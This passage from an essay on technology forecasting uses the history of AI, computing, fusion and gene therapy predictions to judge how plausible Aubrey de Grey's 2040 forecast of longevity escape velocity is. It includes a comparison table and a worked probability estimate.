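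AI forecasts were too early for decades. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In *The AI Illusion* (2026), Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on speech recognition, recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural conversation with machines was "only a few years away", and that they kept saying so for decades. He writes that natural conversation took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

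Forecasters then began to underestimate AI progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated progress, though by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

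AI is therefore the best counterexample to the argument that ageing forecasts should be dismissed because earlier ones failed. A field can disappoint people for forty years and then move faster than they expect. But Todd's forecasts covered months or a few years, and researchers could test each new AI model within days. His results don't show that people also underestimate progress in fields where a single test takes years.

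### Does ageing research have a steady trend?

Albright thinks forecasters did well on computers because they had a trend to follow. By 1967 computers were steadily becoming cheaper and more powerful. Lower costs let more people experiment with them, and their inventions kept the trend going. A forecaster could estimate what a computer would be able to do in 2000 without knowing who would build it or how.

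Fusion shows why the falling cost matters. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the standard measure of a fusion reactor's performance doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as computer chips improved. But each advance needed a larger, more expensive machine, and progress slowed when the next machine cost billions of dollars.

LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* notes that researchers have found similar trends in many technologies, but that exponential growth at first looks the same as growth that later levels off.

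Ageing research has several possible trends.

*The cost of reading DNA* has fallen even faster than the cost of computing. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, so the price halved roughly every 14 months. This makes many experiments cheaper, but the almost 200,000-fold fall reflects progress in reading genes rather than in treating people, and it has not led to a drug that slows human ageing.

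*Records for mouse lifespan* are a much closer measure of progress towards treating ageing, but they have hardly moved. The longest-lived laboratory mouse on record died in 2003, a week short of its fifth birthday. It lived that long because researchers had disabled a gene before it was born, so it was not an example of treatment. No laboratory mouse seems to have lived longer since. The largest gain in median lifespan from drugs was 26% in 2014, from rapamycin in females, and about 30% in 2025, from rapamycin with trametinib. The two studies used different mice, so even this small rise may not be real. Calorie restriction, first tested in rats in the 1930s, can still extend lifespan by as much or more.

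Some reports give larger numbers. Smith (2022) writes in National Geographic that rapamycin can increase the life expectancy of middle-aged mice by as much as 60%, but that figure counts only their remaining life. On a similar measure, the LEV Foundation's best interim result in 2024 was 66%, which is not a steep rise either.

*The number of new drugs per dollar* fell for decades. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues calculated that the number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline seems to have stopped in about 2010. Even if the number of drugs per dollar began doubling every nine years, it would take about 60 years to return to its 1950 level.

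Life expectancy has followed a long and fairly steady trend, which is why the actuaries could predict it. Extending that trend gives gains of a few years by mid-century, and even that may be too high. Olshansky argues that extending a trend mathematically doesn't account for the limits of the body. He told BioWorld's Haycock that the same method would predict that the record for running a mile will eventually fall to one minute.

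None of these tracks how much younger a treatment can make an old animal or person, and at what cost, which is what forecasters most need to know. A reliable biomarker of ageing would help with forecasts as well as trials, because researchers could measure their progress every year instead of waiting for mice to die. Until they have one, an early date for escape velocity depends on a trend that hasn't started or that nobody can yet detect.

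### Which comparison fits ageing?

De Grey gives at least an even chance of reaching escape velocity by 2040, 14 years away. The table shows how long the wait would be if his forecast were too early or too late by the same proportion as each of four earlier estimates.

| Earlier estimate | Expected wait | Actual wait | De Grey's 2040 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd in 2025: AI almost solves the FrontierMath test | About 5 years | About 1 year | 2029 |
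| Gene therapy in 1990: first patient to approval, at the average pace | 10.5 years | 22 years, in Europe | 2055 |
| RAND in 1964: controlled fusion power | 22 years | At least 62 years | 2065 or later |
| Simon and Newell in 1957: a computer becomes chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 2082 |

These are famous cases, not a random sample, so the dates show only how much the result depends on which technology ageing is compared with. FrontierMath is the least comparable to ageing, because AI systems could attempt the whole test and be scored almost immediately.

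Gene therapy is the closest match for ER-100, a partial reprogramming treatment, because both put genes into a patient's cells. If ER-100 took as long to get from its first patient in 2026 to approval as gene therapy did, regulators would approve it in 2048 in Europe and 2053 in the United States, rather than in 2036 as the average pace suggests. But researchers have since learned to deliver genes more safely, so ER-100 should be able to move faster.

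Fusion is a better match for damage repair as a whole. A fusion power station produces no useful electricity until all its main parts work together, and de Grey expects only small gains in lifespan until doctors can combine most of the repairs. Years of progress on the parts may therefore bring little or no improvement in electricity output or lifespan. Both also need large sums of money before anyone can demonstrate success.

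Kurzweil and Amodei would choose computing as the comparison, because they expect AI to make biology improve in the same way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will do this in time. If it does, they give a forecast of escape velocity by 2040 an 80% chance, the success rate that Albright's judges found for forecasts about computers. If it doesn't, they give the forecast 10%, well below the usual success rate of about a third, because most of the forecasts in Mullins's sample were far less ambitious. The overall chance is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%, and two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that AI changes biology. Giving that possibility 5% would make the overall chance 13.5%, and giving it 50% would make it 45%.

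The choice of comparison matters much less for the easier events. The date of a result from TAME, for example, depends mainly on when someone pays for the trial.
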